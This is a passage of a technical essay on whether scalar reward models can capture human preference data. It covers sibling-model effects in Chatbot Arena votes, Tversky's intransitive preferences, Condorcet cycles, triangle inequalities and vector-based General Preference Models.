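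Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Comparing direct results with results through shared opponents across all pairs showed the same pattern, without fitting the full model. The log-odds from direct results were 1.28 times those from shared opponents for versions of the same model, 1.23 times for different sizes of the same model, 1.10 times for models from the same lab, and 0.99 times for unrelated models.

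Arena often tests a new model heavily against its predecessor just after launch, but this probably doesn't explain the effect. With separate scores for every week, the version multiplier was still 1.36, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The small number of families is a more serious limitation, since the version estimate rests on 17 pairs and the size estimate on 49.

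The treatment of ties changes the size of the effect:

| Votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, each tie as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When comparing two versions, they seem either to see no difference that matters or to choose quite decisively. Preference datasets often force a choice. If people who see no difference then choose at random, counting each tie as half a win approximates the result. The multipliers are smallest in the row that counts ties this way.

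The 2025 release has 53 newer models and about a thirteenth as many votes as the earlier one. The three multipliers estimated from it jointly differ from 1 (p = 0.004), but there are too few votes to establish each one firmly. The estimates are compatible with the earlier ones but too imprecise to show that the effect stayed the same size.

Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the family labels with measures of how similar two models' answers were. In the 2025 data, votes were 1.12 times as decisive for each additional standard deviation of similarity in wording, and the family labels then added almost no information. In the 2024 data, similarity in formatting predicted decisiveness best, and the family labels still added information. In both years, similarity in meaning predicted decisiveness less well than similarity in wording or formatting. Votes were less decisive when the answers differed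 greatly in length. These are correlations, and models from one family share much besides wording.

Correcting the scores for this hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues froze the multipliers and applied them to newer models, they could not show that the predicted odds improved.

### From models to single answers

Arena scores a model over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore warn that their result doesn't show that reward models have the same problem. For example, suppose the Bradley-Terry rule holds exactly on every prompt. One model scores 0.5 points higher than its sibling on every prompt, so it wins 62% of the votes. Against an unrelated model, it leads by 2.5 points on half the prompts and trails by 1.5 on the other half. The average gap is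 again 0.5 points, but the average win rate is only 55%. Votes between siblings would therefore look more decisive, even though a single score for each answer fits the votes on every prompt exactly.

Sibling models tend to be strong and weak on the same prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge answers to 200 prompts, the correlation between answering models' shares of wins was 0.35 for siblings and 0.09 for unrelated models. They also tested whether adding a near-copy of one answer to a choice between two would draw votes mostly from the answer it resembled. It did when they pooled all prompts, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the average shift was 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges showed a clear effect.

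Differences between prompts may not fully explain the multipliers. Giving the Arena models separate scores for 20 topics did not remove them, although topics that broad still include many different prompts.

The test closest to the reward-model case used 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. When both summaries came from the same model, the multiplier was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), but it was 1.02 in the training split alone. Votes also became less decisive as two model-written summaries grew more similar in meaning, the opposite of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues call this test inconclusive. The strong evidence that decisiveness depends on the pair in text is therefore about models, and for single answers this remains a plausible hypothesis.

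### Differences that people fail to notice

A different explanation starts from the effort of judging. Xing models each label as

log-odds of A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here, value means what the rater would conclude after careful thought. The attention multiplier β sets how much the difference in value affects the label, and η represents habits such as favouring the answer shown first. The formula draws on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. β is low when a comparison takes a lot of effort.

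A vote of 55% to 45%, with log-odds of 0.2, can then come from two answers that differ in value by 0.2 and that raters read with full attention (β = 1), or from a difference of 2 with β = 0.1. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". More votes on the pair can't separate them, because they only improve the estimate of β times the difference in value. A fluent answer with a buried factual error might be a hidden case, and a reward model trained on such votes would barely penalize the error.

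If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, a single score per answer still works, because every score difference shrinks by the same factor. Single scores also work when a bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, applies to each answer separately, although the scores then include that bias. They generally fail when β varies from pair to pair.

Bakshi and colleagues found that near-copies were more decisive, which limited attention could also explain. When two texts match almost everywhere, the remaining difference can be easy to spot, and Xing's β would then be high. Bakshi and colleagues count the result against this account because they argue that limited attention should make hard-to-distinguish pairs less decisive. Without η, the two formulas are the same, with the multiplier called k in one and β in the other. The multiplier depends on how much the answers share under correlated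 noise, and on how easily people notice the difference that matters under limited attention.

Correlated noise and limited attention predict different votes on some pairs. If two long calculations are identical except for one wrong digit, correlated noise predicts a decisive vote for the correct one, while limited attention predicts a vote near 50–50. If two answers have nothing in common and one plainly ignores the question, limited attention predicts a vote as decisive as the difference in value warrants. Correlated noise predicts a less decisive vote for that pair than for two nearly identical answers with the same gap in score.

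An experiment could vary resemblance and visibility independently, estimate each answer's score from its contests with other answers, and highlight the relevant difference for half of the raters. Highlighting should make votes on the hidden differences much more decisive if the attention account is right, but should have little effect if the correlated-noise account is right. We can't tell from the Arena votes which account is right, and the many ties between siblings suggest that both processes may occur, with some visitors missing the difference and others voting on it.

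Response times could also help. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the true difference between the bars. The steepness of the choice curve varied sixfold between people. Mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, so response times gave information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not. It is still unknown whether this holds for people reading long answers.

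### Judging alone and judging side by side

A competing option can also change which features people judge by. Hsee (1996) tested this on college students in four experiments in *The evaluability hypothesis*. One experiment used two second-hand music dictionaries, both published in 1993. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries, and others saw only one.

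Music dictionary A has 10,000 entries, and music dictionary B has 20,000 entries but a torn cover. According to the essay collection Read the Sequences, people who saw only one of them would pay $24 on average for A and $20 for B, while people who saw both would pay $19 for A and $27 for B. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who see only B can't easily judge the number, but they can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Those who also see A can compare the number of entries, and B's extra entries matter more to them than its cover.

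Hsee (1998) found the same reversal when one option contained everything in the other. One dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People valued the smaller set more when they judged the sets separately, but the larger set more when they saw both together. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies with such reversals.

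Judging options side by side corrects an obvious mistake about the dinnerware, but it isn't always better than judging them separately. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare options side by side and then experience only the one they chose. A difference that decides the comparison may matter little afterwards. The economics blog post *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) suggests that the larger dictionary may usually be worse because it is heavier and slower to search. Chatbot users usually see only one answer, so side-by-side labels could overstate small differences that those users would never notice.

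### Why the mismatch leaves room for a score

A scalar reward model reads each answer alone, but its training labels come from annotators who saw both answers, so it doesn't necessarily judge like the people who saw one dictionary.

Suppose that each extra thousand entries adds 0.1 to the log-odds that raters prefer a dictionary, and an undamaged cover adds 0.4. Then A, with 10,000 entries and an undamaged cover, has a score of 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, while B, with 20,000 entries and a damaged cover, has a score of 2.0. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 65% of people prefer B. A person who sees B alone doesn't know how to value 20,000 entries, but a network can learn their value from thousands of earlier comparisons and use it to score B alone. In Hsee's study, the preference reversed depending on whether people priced the dictionaries separately or together, so a model that gives each dictionary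 a single score can match either set of prices but not both.

Bradley-Terry scores can fail to fit preferences when the weights change from one side-by-side comparison to the next. A third dictionary, C, has 10,000 entries and a torn cover, for a score of 1.0. With fixed weights, the log-odds are 0.6 for B over A and 0.4 for A over C, which sum to the 1.0 for B over C. But if a large difference in entries distracts raters from the cover, the cover might count for only 0.1 when they compare B with A. The log-odds for B over A would then rise to 0.9, and 0.9 + 0.4 no longer equals 1.0. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these preferences exactly, although the majorities still follow the order B, A, C, and another increasing rule for turning scores into probabilities could reproduce them. Larger shifts in the weights from pair to pair can reverse a majority and produce a cycle.

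## Where do preference cycles come from?

A preference cycle can arise within one person, whose rule for comparing answers ranks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can also arise from adding up the votes of people who each rank the answers consistently but disagree with one another. Both sources can produce the same majorities in a dataset, but they call for different models, because people with consistent rankings could each be modeled with their own scalar reward.

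### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, which looks sensible but produces cycles. A person compares two options on the attribute they care about most and picks the better one if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the person decides by the next attribute. In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQ scores are within three points of each other, the employer hires the more experienced one.

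Take three chatbot answers to the same question:

| Answer | Factual errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 1 | 300 |

Suppose a reader cares most about accuracy but regards a difference of one error as too small to matter. A has one more error than B, and B has one more than C, but A is the shortest and C the longest. The reader prefers A to B and B to C because the preferred one is shorter in each pair, but prefers C to A because C has two fewer errors. The reader would make these choices every time, so the cycle does not come from noise or a change of mind.

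Tversky thought that people do this outside the laboratory too. He imagined a buyer who starts with a $2,089 car and agrees to power steering, a radio and power brakes, each for a sum that seems negligible next to the price. After several more additions the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may now prefer the basic model.

### Comparing attribute by attribute

A threshold isn't necessary for a cycle. Tversky's additive difference model covers a much wider family of rules, in which a person compares two options on each attribute separately and then adds up the advantages. The person prefers A to B if

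φ₁( u₁(A) − u₁(B) ) + φ₂( u₂(A) − u₂(B) ) + … > 0

Here u₁(A) is the value of A on the first attribute, and φ₁ is an increasing function that turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage. Swapping A and B only flips the sign of the advantage. If every φ multiplies its input by a constant, the sum is a total score for A minus a total score for B.

Now suppose the advantage of accuracy grows with the square of the difference in errors, so that one fewer error is worth 1 point and two fewer are worth 4, while every 100 words saved is worth 1.5. Then A beats B by 1.5 to 1, B beats C by 1.5 to 1, and C beats A by 4 to 3. This reader's preferences form a cycle even though the reader uses all the information about every pair.

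Tversky proved when such a rule stays transitive:

- With one attribute, it always does.
- With two attributes, it does only if the two functions have the same shape, up to a change of units: φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive constant t.
- With three or more attributes, it does only if every φ is linear.

Squaring the length differences as well would satisfy the condition for two attributes. A would then beat B by 1.5 to 1 and C by 6 to 4. With a third attribute, cycles become possible again. Suppose A earns 3 points for accuracy, 1 for clarity and 0 for tone, while B earns 0, 3 and 2, and C earns 2, 0 and 4. With squared differences, A beats B by 9 to 8, B beats C by 9 to 8, and C beats A by 16 to 2. By the theorem, a cycle exists somewhere among all the options that the attributes could describe, but a particular handful of answers may well contain none.

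Tversky also showed that if the choice probability is an increasing function of the sum and there are at least three attributes, weak stochastic transitivity implies strong stochastic transitivity. So this kind of comparison can't produce the table 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 unless it also produces cycles among some other options. The near-copy effect needs a different mechanism, such as correlated noise.

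Tversky argued that people are more likely to form an overall value for each option when they see options one at a time, and more likely to compare attribute by attribute when they see one attribute at a time. He compared this with two kinds of election campaign, one where each candidate presents a whole programme and one where the candidates answer issue by issue. Annotators usually see two complete answers side by side, which allows either method.

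### Tversky's gambles

Tversky built five gambles to test whether people follow such a rule. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He predicted that people would take the bigger prize when they compared neighbours, and the better odds when they compared the first and last gambles.

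Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six participants' majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected this property for five of them. The first participant chose the gamble with the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the two prizes were adjacent in size, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

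The pattern depended heavily on the spacing between the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it in a short test with these gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he shrank the steps in the prize.

He also had students choose between college applicants with percentile ranks for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. He kept 15 of 36 students and spaced the applicants to suit each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples were intransitive. The expected share was 20% under the best-fitting transitive probabilities and 30% under the threshold rule.

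Tversky said he was looking for conditions that produce cycles, not estimating how common cycles are. His conditions required a sequence of options, each better than the last on the main attribute by a margin small enough to ignore, and worse on the others. Chatbot answers that get longer and slightly more accurate would fit that description, but there is no reason to expect most sets of answers to follow this pattern.

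### Consistent people, circular majorities

The other source of cycles needs no odd rule at all. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet noticed that majorities can go in a circle even if no voter does, as in the earlier case of three equal groups whose rankings add up to a cycle of two-thirds majorities. Those groups could be readers with different needs, choosing between a short answer A, a full explanation B and a step-by-step walk-through C:

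| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A | B | C |
| Students | B | C | A |
| Beginners | C | A | B |

If these are the only three rankings, a cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the readers, even if the groups differ in size. With 45% experts, 30% students and 25% beginners, the majorities are 70%, 75% and 55%.

Cycles can also arise without groups of this kind, if some answers divide people more than others do. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, recall a set of four dice with these faces:

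- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. If each die represents an answer and its faces are the values that different readers put on it, then everyone finds B decent, while C delights a third of readers and disappoints the rest. Makhijani and Ugander prove that cycles are impossible if the variation around each option's score is independent and has the same distribution for every option, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

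### How often would a group produce a cycle?

Liu and colleagues estimated how easily disagreement leads to cycles by generating populations at random. People can rank three answers in six ways, so each population was defined by the share of people who hold each ranking. About 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities. This method treats every division of opinion as equally likely, so the figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur in real populations.

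They also asked what happens as the number of answers grows. In their simplest case, at least three labelers each pick a ranking of n answers at random, with all rankings equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle among the labelers' majorities is then at least

1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one exponentially fast. The same form of bound holds under the Luce model, which lets some answers be better than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, picking the next answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues assume that all the weights lie between two fixed bounds, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of labelers. They conclude that reward models will almost surely fail to capture human preferences.

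The conclusion is much stronger than the mathematics supports, partly because "at least one cycle" is an easy condition to meet. Suppose three labelers rank answers at random. Three given answers form a cycle only if the labelers hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example, one each, or the three reversed rankings. That happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Ten answers contain 120 triples, so we should expect six or seven cyclic triples, and a set with none is unlikely. The expected share of cyclic triples remains 5.6% however many answers there are.

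Counting cycles can also exaggerate how many pairs are out of order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who compares 102 objects numbered 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, except that 0 beats 101. This one exception creates 100 cyclic triples, but ranking the objects by number matches 5,150 of the 5,151 preferences.

Differences in quality make cycles rarer still. For three answers with Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. The chance that three labelers produce a cycle then drops from 5.6% to 2.5%. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, where 83% prefer the better answer in each neighbouring pair, it is 0.13%. The bounds on the weights matter because they force many answers to be nearly tied as the number of answers grows. Near-ties are realistic for sixteen answers sampled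 from one language model, but they are also the pairs where a wrong order matters least.

There is a deeper problem with the inference. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeler ranks A above B with probability

λ(A) / ( λ(A) + λ(B) )

where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A scalar reward model can therefore express exactly how likely a new person is to prefer A, for every pair. The cycles belong to the majorities of the particular labelers who happened to vote. If the answers stay the same and have different weights, the majorities settle into the order of the weights as more labelers vote. Liu and colleagues' conclusion holds if those few labelers are the whole population that a model has to match. If they are a sample of a larger public, the theorem mostly describes sampling noise. Cycles that survive in a large population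 need something like Condorcet's groups, with stable and different tastes, and the Luce model contains no such groups.

Even a real cycle may not affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three of four answers form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of preferences. But they prove that, under the same assumptions, an answer that beats all others (a Condorcet winner) also becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three labelers, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it.

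### The triangle inequality

Take any consistent ranking of A, B and C, and count how many of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" it agrees with. The count can't be three, because that would be a cycle, and it can't be zero, because that would be the opposite cycle. It is always one or two. Averaging over any mixture of rankings keeps the count between those limits:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

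This is the triangle inequality. It applies to a group of people with different rankings, and also to one person whose ranking changes from moment to moment. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five options, if every triple satisfies the inequality, some mixture of consistent rankings produces the whole table. Larger sets must meet further conditions.

Condorcet's groups give a sum of exactly 2, the largest that a mixture of consistent rankings can produce. The reader who ignores a difference of one error gives a sum of 3, so no such mixture can reproduce that reader's preferences. The table 0.73, 0.73, 0.40 also exceeds the limit, since 0.73 + 0.73 + 0.60 = 2.06. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, at least 46% must hold both preferences. Those people also prefer A to C if they are consistent, but in the table only 40% prefer A to C.

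Choices can fail the test even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But the professor picks C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, above the limit of 2. A professor with consistent rankings would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

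The inequality separates two ways of combining the same criteria. Suppose a rater ranks three answers A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for tone. If the rater judges each comparison by one criterion chosen at random, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability two thirds each, for a sum of 2. If the rater considers all three criteria and picks the answer that wins on two of them, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, for a sum of 3. Makhijani and Ugander built a statistical model on this kind of majority vote among criteria. They show that with three criteria and some noise, it can reproduce any pairwise probabilities for three options.

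Using the test on preference data takes some care:

- It needs individual votes. If a dataset keeps only the majority verdict of three annotators per pair, Condorcet's 67% turns into 74%, and the sum rises to 2.22 although every annotator is consistent.
- The same mixture of people has to judge all three pairs. If experts judged one pair and beginners another, the sum could exceed 2 for that reason alone.
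- It takes a lot of votes near the limit. About 700 on each pair would put a sum of 2.06 two standard errors above 2.
- A sum below 2 doesn't prove that people are consistent. Someone who follows a circular rule only 65% of the time on each pair gives a sum of 1.95.

### Did Tversky's participants really have circular preferences?

Weak stochastic transitivity, the condition Tversky tested, can fail even if a person is consistent at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings on different days, and her choices over a term form a two-thirds cycle like Condorcet's. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) had likewise traced the controversy over Tversky's result to a statistical analysis that did not allow for different true orders, in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences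 predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to data from Tversky's eight participants, six participants violated at least one inequality, but only one participant did so significantly (p = 0.01). Another participant's result was borderline (p = 0.05 after rounding). Most of the violations were small. For the gambles with prizes of $5.00, $4.25 and $4.00, for example, the first participant's sum was 2.15, which is only about one standard error above the limit of 2 with 20 choices per pair. The participant with the significant result had a sum of 2.35 for the same gambles.

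They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at current prices, a set of gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 resulting tables, two broke the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across people in earlier studies, which resemble preference data more closely. Twelve broke the inequalities, four of them significantly, which is about as many significant violations as chance would produce.

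These results show that shifting but consistent rankings can explain most of the data, but they don't rule out that some people use a circular rule. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would catch 77% of tables that no mixture can produce, but they drew those tables at random, and many would lie far outside the limits. The choices of a person who follows the threshold rule with some noise lie close to the limits, where the test is more likely to miss them. For example, the choices of Tversky's fourth participant are compatible with a mixture (p = 0.25), yet he described the threshold rule when Tversky interviewed him, explaining that he chose the higher payoff when the difference between two gambles was small and the better odds when it was big.

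Researchers still dispute whether cycles come from a circular rule within one person or from a mixture of rankings. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, fitted a simplified additive difference model to Tversky's task and report that many individuals break weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts. But a mixture of rankings can also break weak stochastic transitivity, so this result doesn't settle the dispute. For gambles, at least, there is little convincing evidence of a circular rule within one person, even though Tversky designed the options to produce one.

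### Several orderings inside one language model

Language models also produce cycles when they are asked to make the same comparisons many times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain these cycles as a mixture of orderings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues do for people. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

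They first tested whether a single ordering with independent noise could account for the choices. For each model and task, they measured how far the probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with the shortfall that one noisy ordering would show by chance. In nearly all cases the measured shortfall was too large for chance to explain, and it remained too large when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

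They then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each choice, it draws one ordering k at random and prefers item i to item j with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) σ( θ(i) − θ(j) )

where θ holds the scores of the items in that ordering and α is the chance of a coin flip. The scores and α differ from one ordering to the next. To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the choices on a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering or better. It helped most on the sacrifice and half-life tasks.

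It is less clear what the orderings represent. On the factual tasks they can't be competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about one city. Mixing also can't explain all the results. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced practically one ordering, although the earlier test had ruled out a single ordering there too. A violation of strong transitivity also needn't involve a cycle. Correlated noise between similar items would cause such a violation, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this noise from multiple orderings.

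### A score for each annotator

If cycles come from people who disagree, a model can represent them without reading two answers together. It gives each group k its own score and averages the predictions:

P(A over B | x) = Σₖ πₖ σ( rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B) )

Here πₖ is the group's share of the population, and each rₖ depends on only one answer. For the experts, students and beginners above, suppose each group's first, second and third choices score 6, 3 and 0. The model then predicts a 64% majority in each comparison in the cycle, and larger gaps between the scores bring the majorities closer to two thirds. This is a factored preference model with three numbers per answer, so comparing K answers still takes K passes through the network. Since it is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, it satisfies the triangle inequality. A joint pairwise model would be more expressive only on tables that violate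 this inequality, or if there are too many groups to list.

Human votes on the driverless-car dilemmas suggest that such groups can exist. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that split the votes into an ordering that protects children and pregnant women (59% of the weight), one that puts doctors and executives ahead of them (26%), and a smaller third one. A single score would average these into a ranking that may suit neither of the larger groups.

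A developer can easily fit separate scores for each person or group if the dataset records who gave each label and has enough labels from each. Otherwise, the developer has to infer the groups, and pairwise votes may not determine them. Suppose every pair among three answers splits 50–50. This could happen because half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or because all six possible rankings are equally common. The shares of people holding each ranking involve five unknowns, but the pairwise votes provide only three numbers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a specific formula for each ordering and using many items. On simulated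 data, their method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

Separate scores don't help with a rater who follows the threshold rule, because that rater's own choices fit no score. The developer then has to decide whether the model should learn the cycle. Most of Tversky's participants said that preferences should be transitive, and he cites evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to revise them. Asking raters to count the errors in each answer separately might prevent the cycle. A joint model trained on their side-by-side choices would instead learn to favour the answer with three errors over the one with two, and the one with two over the one with one, even though the raters do care about errors.

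## Can a model represent cycles while reading each answer alone?

A model that reads each answer alone can represent cycles if it gives each group of people its own score, but only cycles that a mixture of consistent rankings could produce. A rater who follows a circular rule can produce cycles that no such mixture could. Zhang and colleagues propose a factored preference model, the General Preference Model, that does not have this limit. With two numbers per answer, it can represent any preferences among three answers.

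### Replacing the subtraction with a product

The model reads the prompt and one answer and outputs a vector instead of a score. In the smallest version, answer A becomes (a₁, a₂) and answer B becomes (b₁, b₂). The log-odds of preferring A to B are

ℓ(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B flips the sign, so the two probabilities always sum to one and the order of the answers has no effect.

The formula equals the length of A's vector times the length of B's, times the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. Each answer therefore beats every answer that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Now place three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

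- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The log-odds are 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, so the model predicts a majority of about 70% for the first answer in each pair. The three probabilities sum to 2.11, more than any mixture of consistent rankings can reach. Longer vectors make the majorities larger.

The cycle can be asymmetrical. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −0.4) reproduce the earlier table (0.73, 0.73 and 0.40), whose log-odds are 1.0, 1.0 and −0.4. Similar vectors can produce any three log-odds.

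The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is the same for every answer. If the second number is 1 and the first is the score, the formula becomes r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), the difference in scores. The vectors then all end on a straight line to one side of the origin, so they can't surround it, and no cycle is possible.

Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers. The model applies the formula to each pair and adds the results. In the version that Zhang and colleagues trained, an added output layer turns the language model's last hidden state into the vector and rescales it to length 1. Another component, the gate, reads only the prompt and sets a non-negative weight for each pair. With only two numbers, the rescaling puts the vectors on a circle instead of a line, so the model can only approximate the Bradley-Terry model. With four numbers, it can reproduce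 the Bradley-Terry model exactly as long as the scores stay within a fixed range, because the second pair can take up the leftover length without changing the log-odds.

Comparing sixteen answers takes sixteen passes through the network, as with a scalar reward model, followed by 120 products of short vectors, which add almost no compute.

### Blades, chests and discs

The formula is older than its use with language models. Chen and Joachims published the blade-chest model in 2016 to predict contests between players. It gives each player two vectors, and *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) describes the blade as standing for offence and the chest for defence. One version of the model computes

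log-odds of a over b = blade(a) · chest(b) − blade(b) · chest(a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. If we collect the first number of each pair in the General Preference Model into a blade and the second into a chest, the two formulas are identical. What Zhang and colleagues add is a language model that computes the vectors from text, so the model can compare answers it has never seen. The blade-chest model had to learn a separate pair of vectors for each player from that player's own results. In game theory, the version with two numbers per player is known as the disc game.

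Another blade-chest version uses distances, so that a player does well when their blade is close to the opponent's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) shows how it produces rock-paper-scissors in a plane by placing each object's blade at the same point as the chest of the object it defeats. Multiplying out the squared distances gives twice the product formula plus the difference between the two players' scores, where a player's score is the squared length of their chest vector minus that of their blade vector. Makhijani and Ugander add another score for each player to both versions, so that setting all the vectors to zero leaves the Bradley-Terry model. They remarked in 2018 that very little was known about how long the vectors should be.

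### How vector length limits the preference table

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers, one vector per answer, can reproduce any table of log-odds among k answers. Half of each vector is a marker that identifies the answer, and the rest lists that answer's log-odds against every answer in the set, divided by two. The product of two vectors picks out the relevant entry from each list and adds them. When k is even, a smaller construction in the same paper needs only k numbers per answer.

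Both constructions need longer vectors as the set of answers grows, but a trained model's vectors have a fixed length. This limits the rank of the table of log-odds, which is the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. Vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce every table of rank at most 2k and no others. A Bradley-Terry table has a rank of at most 2. A table without special structure has a rank equal to the number of answers, or one less if that number is odd.

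Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and a joint pairwise model can choose all 120 log-odds independently. A count of the free parameters shows how much of that freedom each factored model keeps:

| Numbers per answer | Log-odds that can vary independently, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| one score | 15 |
| vector of 2 | 29 |
| vector of 4 | 54 |
| vector of 8 | 92 |
| vector of 16 | 120 |

The rank limit is the only difference in expressiveness between a joint model and a model that combines vectors through this product. In principle, the limit applies however long the vectors are, because a prompt has practically unlimited possible answers. It may not matter much in practice, because a low-rank table could describe people's preferences well if they trade off only a few qualities against one another.

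This limit comes from comparing the two vectors with a product, and other ways of comparing them have different limits. For example, a factored model could divide the score gap between two answers by the distance between their vectors, as the moderate utility model does, and produce high-rank tables that contain no cycles.

Getting every majority right is easier than matching every probability. In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove that when only the winner of each pair matters, the vectors' length must still grow at least in proportion to √n to cover every possible pattern of majorities among n answers. Many patterns need much shorter vectors, because the length required for a given pattern grows at most in proportion to the number of answers involved in its out-of-order pairs. For example, short vectors are enough for a long ranking in which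 only a few answers in the middle are out of order with one another.

### An answer that beats a whole cycle

Two numbers per answer are enough for a cycle, but they fail on a very ordinary situation. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle because each is flawed in a different way, and people prefer a fourth answer D, which has none of the flaws, to all of them. For any four vectors of two numbers, the log-odds satisfy

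ℓ(A, B) ℓ(C, D) + ℓ(B, C) ℓ(A, D) + ℓ(C, A) ℓ(B, D) = 0

In the cycle, ℓ(A, B), ℓ(B, C) and ℓ(C, A) are all positive. If D beat all three answers, ℓ(A, D), ℓ(B, D) and ℓ(C, D) would all be negative, so the left side would be negative, but it must be zero. If D lost to all three, the left side would be positive, which is also impossible. The geometry gives the same result, since D beats only answers within half a turn of it, and three answers that fit within half a turn can't form a cycle.

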